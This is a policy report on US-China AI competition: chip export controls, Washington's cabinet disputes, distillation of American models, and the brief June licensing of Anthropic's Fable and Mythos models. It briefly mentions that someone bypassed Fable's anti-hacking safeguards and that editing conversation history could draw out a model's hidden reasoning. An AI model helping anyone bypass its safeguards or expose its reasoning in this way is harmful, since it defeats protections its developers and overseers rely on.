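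Colette Kress, Huang's temporary replacement, announced the halt on November 17 and left these products out of Nvidia's sales forecast. According to AsiaOne, she did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. It came after Beijing's restrictions and Huang's resignation, either of which could have contributed. Washington had not withdrawn the January policy, so it still allowed the sales.

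### Chinese companies outside China

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may try to buy it through a foreign subsidiary. The 2023 revision was meant to prevent this, but by mid-2026 officials worried that Chinese companies had acquired Blackwell chips this way (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). On May 31 BIS issued guidance that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) described a gap in enforcement that may have lasted 18 months. Officials disagreed about whether the rules had ever allowed such sales. If the rules already prohibited them, the failure was in enforcement, and clearer wording would not fix it.

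A Chinese company can also rent chips from a foreign owner. An engineer in Beijing can train a model in a Malaysian data centre without any chip entering China. American controls applied mainly to the movement of chips, so much of this renting was legal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access to advanced AI chips in November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a licence requirement for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump was due to meet Xi in China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China*.

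The rule can fit with the H200 policy, though it may look like a reversal. If a Chinese company can rent Blackwells in Malaysia, it has less reason to buy H200s from Nvidia, and it gains access to the chips that Trump said he would hold back. So someone who wants to sell China older chips and keep the newest for Americans also has reason to limit remote access to the newest. Confronters would restrict it because they want China to have less compute of any kind.

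### The dispute in the Cabinet

The Commerce Department also had to decide how to handle companies that officials suspected of diverting chips to China. The main one was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. Caputo and Curi report that Trump approved action on suspected diversion three times in 2026 (in May, in August and on November 5) and that Lutnick held it up each time.

At a White House Situation Room meeting on November 5, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Lutnick why his department had not imposed the curbs. Secretary of State and National Security Adviser Marco Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer sided with Bessent. Lutnick seemed to agree but said he needed to check with the president. Someone proposed doing so that day, and the group went to the Oval Office. Trump telephoned Elon Musk, who also supported the curbs, and told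 the group to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back", and six days later his department still had not acted.

This account comes from six unnamed people who heard the discussions or were briefed on them. Several of those quoted were plainly frustrated with Lutnick. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and would not immediately comment on the rest.

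On this account, Bessent and Greer both wanted the curbs even though they had led the 2025 trade talks with China, so the officials were not simply split between confrontation and trade. Lutnick's warning that the curbs would start a trade war is an argument for engagement. But he also had a reason to stop diversion, because he wanted to sell older chips while keeping a one-step lead, and smuggled Blackwells would remove that lead.

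The matter became more urgent in May, when officials circulated a classified memo warning about Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed employee whom US intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. According to one of Caputo and Curi's sources, Bessent, Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, then pressed Lutnick and his undersecretary, Jeffrey Kessler, to act, but the two refused. China denies that the woman has links to its intelligence services. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, but the company denies wrongdoing.

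### Three bills in Congress

The scandal had its clearest effect in Congress. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied, with White House support, to keep the Gain AI Act out of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defence policy. That act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. But in December 2026, the House's final NDAA text contained three export control bills, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

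Supporters attach such measures to the NDAA because Congress passes it every year, whereas a separate bill may never reach a vote. The provisions below come from the bills as introduced. Some may differ in the final text, because House and Senate negotiators could still change details as they combined the bills.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. The administration already refuses these sales, but the law would prevent it from changing its mind during that period. In August 2025 Trump said he might allow a weakened Blackwell, and four months later he approved the H200, although Washington had for years refused to allow sales of chips that powerful. As introduced, the bill would also give Congress 30 days to review and block licences for less powerful AI chips, much as it can with large arms sales.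 Congress could then stop shipments of the H200 without banning it outright.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require exported AI chips to have some way of verifying their location. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. One way to verify a chip's location is to send it a coded message from a server at a known place and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler cannot speed up the reply, so a chip in Beijing cannot pass for one in Singapore. But a smuggler can disconnect the chip, and inspectors would then know that it had stopped replying but not where it was.

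The Match Act, as introduced, would press allies to match American limits on chipmaking machines and their maintenance. If they did not, Washington would apply its own rules to equipment made abroad with American parts or technology. BIS showed the Netherlands and Japan deference in 2024, and the bill would replace much of it with this threat. The Business Times names ASML among the companies whose sales to China lawmakers want to block. The bill might close the largest remaining gap in the controls, but the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to enforce rules they had not chosen against some of their own most valuable companies.

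The bills predate the scandal. By July they were set to join the Senate's version of the NDAA, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. When Trump met Xi in September, Senate Democrats pressed him on AI export controls, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports. Some conservatives objected to the bills. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, asked for a defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

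The larger obstacle was that the chip measures depended on the NDAA, which lacked the bipartisan support they had. An earlier version of the bill passed the House in July by only 216 votes to 212, and Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) attributes both disputes mainly to Trump's war in Iran.

At a public hearing in early December, senators questioned Huang about whether he had knowingly helped divert chips to China. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved the three bills shortly before the hearing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed.

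Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, sponsored the text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8. It runs to more than 4,000 pages and would also ban Chinese vehicles from the United States. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. As of December 9, neither chamber had passed this version, so the three bills were not yet law.

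### Which approach each step fits

The controls of 2022 to 2024 fit confrontation's first goal, denying China key technology. But the Biden administration never pursued the second, defeating the Communist Party, and it kept talking to Beijing while it tightened the rules. Trump's H20 ban in April 2025 also fits the first goal.

His decisions to allow the H20 and then the H200 fit engagement through trade. The payments to the government add a motive, revenue, that belongs to none of the approaches. The rule on remote access fits confrontation, or the version of engagement that sells only older chips. The three bills fit confrontation most closely, but even they would not necessarily end sales of the H200.

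None of these steps clearly fits accommodation. The closest is the agreement in late 2025 to suspend the expansion of the Entity List and China's limits on rare earths, since each government gave up a measure that hurt the other. But the truce lasted only a year and left America's alliances and its commitment to Taiwan unchanged. An accommodationist would want a lasting settlement of both issues, and someone who favours trade could support the truce just as easily.

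Washington has followed no single approach, partly because no one person sets policy. Trump can approve a policy that the Commerce Department then fails to carry out, and Congress can write into law what the president would prefer to keep as a bargaining tool. Chipmakers design products that fall just under each limit, so even an administration with a fixed aim has to keep changing its rules. Beijing also affects the outcome. In 2026, for its own reasons, it kept out most of the H200s that Washington was willing to let China buy, which achieved much of what American hawks had wanted from their own government.

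## AI models, exports to other countries and development at home

Beijing kept most of the H200s out, but many other governments want more American AI chips than they can get. Washington has to decide which of them to supply and on what terms, who may use the best American and Chinese models, and how far to regulate or subsidise AI at home.

| Decision | Confrontation | Engagement | Accommodation | Washington by December 2026 |
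|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI exports to other countries | Supply close allies only, or supply partners before China can (both stated) | Sell widely (stated) | Sell widely, and let buyers deal with China too (inferred) | Dropped country caps, promotes complete systems, requires licences for some countries |
| Chinese models in America | Restrict or ban (stated) | Allow if they pass the same safety tests as American models (stated) | Allow outside sensitive uses (inferred) | Bars them from some government systems; no general ban |
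| American models abroad | Keep the strongest from China and stop copying (stated) | Sell widely after testing (inferred) | Withhold only for military reasons (inferred) | Required licences for two models for 18 days |
| Development at home | Remove rules and add public money, or tighten security (both stated) | Shared tests and accident reports (stated) | No secret drive for superintelligence (inferred) | Fewer rules, faster permits, early government testing |

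Confrontation has two answers in some rows because accelerators and obstructors disagree.

### Which countries should get American AI

Shortly after the 2024 election, the Carnegie Endowment published a study of how widely the United States should share its AI. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Americans and with officials and analysts in cities such as Riyadh, Abu Dhabi and Bangalore, and it describes three strategies: control, diffusion and leverage.

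Supporters of control would keep the best chips, large data centres and model weights (the parameters of a trained model) within a small club of allies. The club would include Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and probably Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but not India, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. A government hosting an American data centre could steal the weights or, if it thought a breakthrough was close, seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Aschenbrenner asked whether Americans wanted such infrastructure "controlled by some capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship". Some supporters also fear that a race among four or five countries would leave even less time for safety testing than a race between two.

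Supporters of diffusion want to sell widely and quickly because they expect the first supplier to keep its customers. They apply Huang's argument about China to the rest of the world. They also argue that American limits on satellite exports may have helped foreign competitors grow, and that exported models carry their makers' political values.

Leverage means selling AI in return for concessions. Its supporters include diplomats who want influence over countries that deal with both Washington and Beijing, and people who want buyers to adopt AI safety standards.

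People who expect transformative AI within a few years tend to favour export controls, because delaying rivals even briefly could then matter. Those who expect it to take decades worry more about losing customers. Controls also work only while China has few chips to export. Once Huawei can supply a country that Washington has refused, the United States loses a customer and that country can still build AI.

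### From country caps to complete systems

The Biden administration combined control with some leverage in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put every other country into one of three tiers:

- Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely.
- China, Russia and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none.
- All the others, among them India, Saudi Arabia, Israel and Poland, faced caps. Through 2027 each could import chips with a combined score of 790 million on BIS's measure, which equals about 50,000 H200s. Companies and governments could get more by accepting security conditions.

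The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, arguing that it had "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. Officials also complained that it treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class.

In July 2025 the administration replaced the caps with a campaign to sell American AI abroad. Its AI Action Plan called for exporting the full American "stack" to allies and partners, and the president directed the Commerce Department by executive order to set up a programme for this. Groups of companies propose packages that run from chips and data centres to models and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The government picks the best proposals and can support them with loans and guarantees. Cai Cuihong, a Fudan University scholar interviewed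 by Guancha.cn in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), sees this as the main change from Biden's policy. In Cai's view, Washington used to concentrate on keeping technology from China and now also competes to get the rest of the world to adopt American technology.

A complete system ties a buyer to the United States more firmly than chips alone, since replacing it means changing several layers at once. Buyers may not see it that way when they sign, because companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI sell "sovereign AI", which promises a country independence. Chang (2026) reports in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* that Stanford researchers found these offers often give governments control over where the computers are located and whose law applies, but not over the technology.

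Washington reinstated some country-based limits on chip exports in November 2026. Its rule on remote access also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, as Morrison Foerster explains. Buyers headquartered in the United States are largely exempt. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia while a Malaysian one needs permission, which moves policy toward renting out computing power instead of selling chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. This fits reports that other departments had lost patience with Lutnick's Commerce Department.

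Saudi Arabia has dealt with both China and the United States. While Washington restricted Saudi access to advanced chips, the kingdom formed joint ventures with the Chinese companies Alibaba and SenseTime and invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, with security and reporting conditions.

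The Chinese deals gave Riyadh partners and models, but it still needed Nvidia for chips. Riyadh therefore had reason to accept American conditions. This makes the deals at least as good evidence for American leverage as for the claim, made by supporters of diffusion, that refusals push buyers toward Beijing.

### Distillation

A foreign laboratory can gain from American AI without buying chips or stealing model weights. One method is distillation, in which the laboratory sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Answers that show the stronger model's reasoning are especially useful because the new model can also learn how to work through a problem. The laboratory still needs compute, but it avoids much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

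Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that developers were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes this as partly a response to the chip controls. If so, the controls have given Chinese laboratories another reason to copy American models, and this copying makes the controls less effective.

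The US government has mostly responded with accusations. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of stealing American AI on an "industrial scale", and the State Department began warning other governments. In July Bessent said the administration could impose sanctions, but officials had taken no punitive action by late November, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026). *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Supporters of stronger action want Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*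 (Hansen, 2026) argues that the act would give American developers more time to make their models safe.

American companies have done more than the government. In October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, a trick that can draw out a model's hidden reasoning (CTB with Zhou Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Such measures may be working. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that they and the new limits on overseas data centres were delaying Z.AI's next flagship model. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it lost all its overseas computing (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Moonshot's estimate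 covers only the loss of compute, and because the two measures came within weeks of each other, it is unclear how much each contributed to Z.AI's delay.

### Chinese models in the United States

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a much lower price. Within days officials were again discussing ways to keep Chinese models out of American companies. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists the Entity List, limits on government purchases and official security warnings among the options. In November the administration was considering a milder plan that would require companies such as Airbnb to say on their websites that they use Chinese models.

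China hawks fear that Beijing is using cheap models to make American companies dependent on it, which is the reverse of Lutnick's plan for China. Open-weight models are poorly suited to this, because a company that has downloaded Alibaba's Qwen can keep running it whatever Alibaba or Beijing does later, and would lose only future versions. The security argument is stronger. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, says that risks remain even when companies run the models on their own computers. Hidden flaws are a plausible example.

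Uko (2026) points out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a ban would also be hard to enforce because anyone can copy a downloaded model. The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans send to a listed company, so listing Moonshot would not clearly forbid anyone from downloading Kimi. The government could still make Chinese models impractical for large companies by pressuring the cloud providers and websites that host them.

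The burden would fall on American users. In October the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models, were all Chinese. This ranking overstates Chinese models' share of total use, because many companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But Chinese models had spread widely enough that a US government website used one from Alibaba to search proposed regulations.

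In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026), Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University proposes an alternative that fits engagement. Independent auditors would test every model, American or Chinese, for dangers in hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Hosts could offer foreign open-weight models only if the models passed. The plan would treat a safe Chinese model as an ordinary competitor, which hawks worried about Chinese influence would not accept. The plan also would not stop someone from sharing an unsafe model privately.

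### Export controls on American models

In June 2026 Washington restricted American models themselves. On June 12 Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick about Fable 5, its most capable publicly available model, and Mythos 5, a related model with fewer safeguards that only selected organisations could use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before letting any foreign person use either model, in any country. That covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

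According to Reuters, Lutnick's letter referred to the risk that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. The government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow method, which uncovered minor flaws that other public models could also find.

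On June 26 a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos again and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. On June 30 Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to let the government test future models before release.

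The legal basis was doubtful. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code, and BIS had advised companies since 2009 that using software over a network was not an export. Commerce could argue that access amounts to export because users can distil the model. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

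The order was stricter than the strategy of control that Carnegie described, because it cut off Britain and Canada as well as China. It may also have hurt defenders more than spies. A simple model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assumes that people without access to an AI model find an adequate substitute at a constant rate *λ* per year, so the chance that they have one after *t* years is 1 − *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for skilled attackers, who can steal or distil models, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. At those rates, 61 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would have a substitute after a year, so restriction would leave a larger share of the defenders without one.

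Commey doesn't conclude that developers should release everything, because release most helps amateur attackers, who have few substitutes. At the same assumed rates, fewer than 5 percent of either group would have found a substitute within 18 days, so such a short order mostly withheld the models from everyone equally.

### Did foreign buyers lose confidence?

The order alarmed foreign governments. A European Commission spokesman said it showed again why Europe needed technological sovereignty. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports similar reactions from politicians in Britain, France, Germany and Finland, several of whom warned that others could now "unplug" their countries.

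Business leaders were surprised too. Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, said that "almost nobody" had previously taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously. The head of UpCloud, a Finnish cloud company, said decision-makers now saw sovereignty as a matter of keeping their businesses running, though his company stood to gain customers from that worry.

There is much less evidence that buyers left American suppliers. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) cites a survey in which 43 percent of organisations put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty, and Warner thought most executives still did the same. The June order made buyers doubt American supply, but they had few alternatives because France's Mistral, Europe's leading developer, trailed the American laboratories.

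Even so, the order weakened other American policies. Through the export programme, the United States asks foreign governments to rely on American technology at every layer, but in June they saw that Washington could withdraw one of those layers overnight. MacCarthy argues that it will also be harder to persuade them to give up Chinese models, which they can keep on their own computers.

### Rivalry with China as an argument at home

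People who want the US government to do less about AI and people who want it to do more both cite competition with China. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan told agencies to remove rules that slow AI development, to consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal money, and to speed up permits for data centres and power plants. It argued that time lost to regulation helps China.

The argument can support useful reforms, but people can also use it to avoid answering local objections. Cai describes a dispute over a data centre in Utah, where someone linked the project's opponents to China and later conceded there was no evidence. Chinese authorities also already review models before release, so anyone arguing against a particular American rule has to show that it delays developers by more than China's rules do, or by enough to matter.

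In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. The program would rely mainly on private companies, unlike the original Manhattan Project, which built its own secret laboratories and factories. It would give AI developers and data centres long-term government contracts and the highest defence priority for their supplies.

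The US government has not adopted this plan. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses national laboratories to build AI for scientific research, and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project. But private companies are still the ones competing to build the most capable general models, and they already spend far more than their Chinese rivals. American private investment in AI was about 23 times China's in 2025, according to figures Cai cites, although these leave out Chinese state funds.

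Deregulation is hard to combine with a crash programme for long, because officials who come to see AI as a decisive weapon are unlikely to let companies release it freely. On June 2, 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an order asking developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. MacCarthy calls the result a "de-facto licensing regime". The administration had promised to remove rules, but it was now deciding who could use particular models, partly out of fear of China.

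### Safety rules, secrecy and foreign researchers

Engagement would weaken the argument that safety rules make America lose to China. MacCarthy's plan would require Chinese developers that want American customers to pass the same tests as American developers, but it would not bind them in China. Cai proposes that the two countries agree on how to test models and notify each other of serious accidents, while keeping their core technology to themselves. Accommodationists have written little about domestic AI policy, but they could accept rules that slowed American AI development somewhat, because they don't think the country's security depends on staying ahead in everything.

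Secrecy is a harder question for both engagement and accommodation. Both are compatible with protecting model weights from theft, since thieves could pass the weights to criminals as well as governments. But engagement would mean publishing test methods and accident reports that some obstructors would keep secret. Accommodation would count most strongly against a secret government project to build superintelligence. If Chinese leaders learned of such a project but could not find out its purpose, they might assume the worst, and Patell and Guest's argument about preventive war would apply.

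Treating foreign researchers as a security risk because of their nationality has drawbacks. For two weeks in June, Anthropic's foreign employees could not legally use models that some of them may have helped to build. A Chinese researcher whom an American laboratory turns away can also take their skills to Moonshot or DeepSeek. Obstructors still have reason to want limits based on nationality, because a researcher under pressure from Beijing could take secrets home, while accelerators have reason to oppose them, because American laboratories depend on people from abroad. Engagement and accommodation both suggest vetting researchers individually, according to the work they do, with strict limits for military projects.

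## Do chip controls keep the United States ahead or build up China's own industry?

Supporters of chip controls believe they slow Chinese AI. Opponents believe they mostly send customers to Huawei and give Beijing more reason to subsidise the company. Both could be right, because controls might hold back Chinese models for several years and still leave China with a stronger chip industry than it would otherwise have had. The two sides disagree about which effect is larger and how soon each will occur.

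### What each side predicts

If Pottinger, Amodei and Chhabra are right, China's shortage of computing power should weaken its models. The gap between the best American and Chinese models should hold steady or widen as American companies install more chips, and Chinese developers should fall further behind when Washington closes a loophole in the controls. Huawei should grow at about the same speed whether or not Nvidia sells to China, because Beijing would pay for that growth anyway.

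The arguments of Huang, Graylin and Triolo imply the opposite, that Chinese developers will find ways around the shortage and the gap will narrow despite the controls. They also imply that Huawei's sales and output will rise fastest after Washington tightens the rules, and more slowly when Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips again. Both sides expect China's chip industry to grow, so growth alone is not evidence against either.

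### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually measure the gap by how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests and keeps some of the questions secret. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index and on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that gives more weight to everyday coding and agent tasks.

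| Measured by | Chinese models | Lag behind the best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

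Epoch AI and CAISI both use item response theory, a method from exam marking. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and the model's chance of success depends on the difference between them. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800.

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the results DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked about two months behind, a quarter of the lag CAISI found. On three mathematics tests, it came within three points of GPT-5.5. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 44 percent against GPT-5.5's 78 percent. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so unpublished tests are better evidence. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department,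 which also runs the export controls. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and Epoch AI independently found a similar lag.

Some widely reported figures make the gap look smaller, but such percentages can shrink simply because both countries' models are approaching the highest possible score. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed by 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent, down from at least 17.5 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

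The gap also varies by skill. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 at designing web pages. But British and American government testers judged it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models at hacking in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

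From 2023 to mid-2026, Chinese models usually trailed American ones by about four to eight months. China did not catch up, as some opponents of the controls had expected it to, and the US lead did not grow steadily. These comparisons leave out models that American companies have not released to the public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and scaling01 projected that a Chinese company would match it around the end of December, nearly nine months later. The gap may now be growing. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

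### Compute and Huawei's chips

The United States leads China by much more in compute than in models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) examined about 500 large AI systems and found 75 percent of their computing power in the United States and 15 percent in China. The data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese owners disclose little. China's share also excludes the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, because the paper counted systems by location.

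The United States has about five times as much compute as China but is only months ahead, partly because following is easier than leading once the leader has shown which methods work. Distillation also helps Chinese developers, who have become good at getting more out of each chip. Test scores also don't measure how many users a country's developers can serve or how many experiments they can run.

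Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, was rated at about 780 trillion operations a second, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. That is about four-fifths the speed of Nvidia's H200 and one-third the speed of its B200. Huawei makes up for this by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of them and is about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's 72-chip rack. It uses nearly four times as much electricity, but China has plenty of it.

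Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C AI chips in 2026. Opponents of the controls can point to this growth as proof that China is building a real competitor, while supporters can point to the forecast that Nvidia's total computing capacity will grow even faster than Huawei's.

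These figures also suggest that factory capacity limits Huawei's sales more than demand does. Restrictions on Nvidia's sales increase demand for Huawei's chips, but restrictions on chipmaking machines limit how many it can supply. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, keeping Nvidia out of China does not increase Huawei's output this year. It may increase output later, because a guaranteed market makes new factories a safer investment. Controls are therefore most likely to build up Chinese industry if Washington blocks chips but lets China buy the machines.

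Smuggling is so hard to measure that nobody can say with confidence how much compute the controls have kept out of China. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into the country the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. CSIS reported that TSMC had also made more than two million processors that ended up with Huawei, which needs two for each of its 910C AI chips. If the high end of the CNAS range is right, weak enforcement partly explains Chinese companies' success in those years.

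### What one quarter of H200 sales could train

A rough calculation shows how much a quantity of chips matters. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the $2.4 billion that Chinese buyers spent on Nvidia's licensed Hopper products in one quarter of 2026 would buy 80,000 H200s. Suppose one company used all of them for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and kept them working at 40 percent of their rated speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The time needed is the total number of operations divided by the number the chips complete each second:

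10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (80,000 × 0.99 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 3.2 million seconds, or about 37 days.

The speed is the H200's score under the US export rules, 15,832, divided by 16, the number of bits in the numbers commonly used for training. That gives 989.5 trillion operations a second. The 40 percent is consistent with Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model, when it got between 38 and 43 percent of the rated speed of up to 16,000 H100s. A company with less practice at running large clusters might do worse.

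The price is the weakest assumption. A Chinese university's October purchase listed H200s at 437,350 yuan each, or more than $60,000, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). At $60,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 40,000 chips and the run would take 73 days. But the university's price probably included tariffs and a reseller's mark-up during a shortage, so Nvidia would have received less. That total may also include products other than H200s.

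Epoch AI's estimates suggest that such a run would use about 30 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3 and seven times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025. It would also use more than OpenAI's GPT-5, but only about a fifth as much as Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Several of these estimates are speculative, but one quarter's sales could have let a Chinese company train a model on the scale of American models from 2025.

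No company received that many. ByteDance and Tencent each had about 10,000 by August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). With 10,000, the run would take more than nine months. Washington's licences allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

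American clusters are far larger. In July 2025 Musk said that the first part of xAI's Colossus 2 would have 550,000 Blackwell chips. Running at the same 40 percent of the B200's rated speed, they would finish the run in less than two and a half days. Sales of 80,000 H200s would help a Chinese developer a great deal, but it would still have far less computing power than the largest American developers.

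Much larger sales would matter more. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong could finish the run in five days, and they have more computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026. At $30,000 each they would cost $18 billion, so the $2.4 billion in sales cannot include most of them. Nvidia may have recorded the rest of the sales in other quarters, or the 600,000 estimate may be too high.

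### What Chinese companies say, and why they order so little

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The scientists from Alibaba and Tencent whom Pottinger quotes made similar complaints in 2026. Companies can exaggerate a shortage to get subsidies or excuse a weak product, but these complaints embarrass a government that promotes self-reliance.

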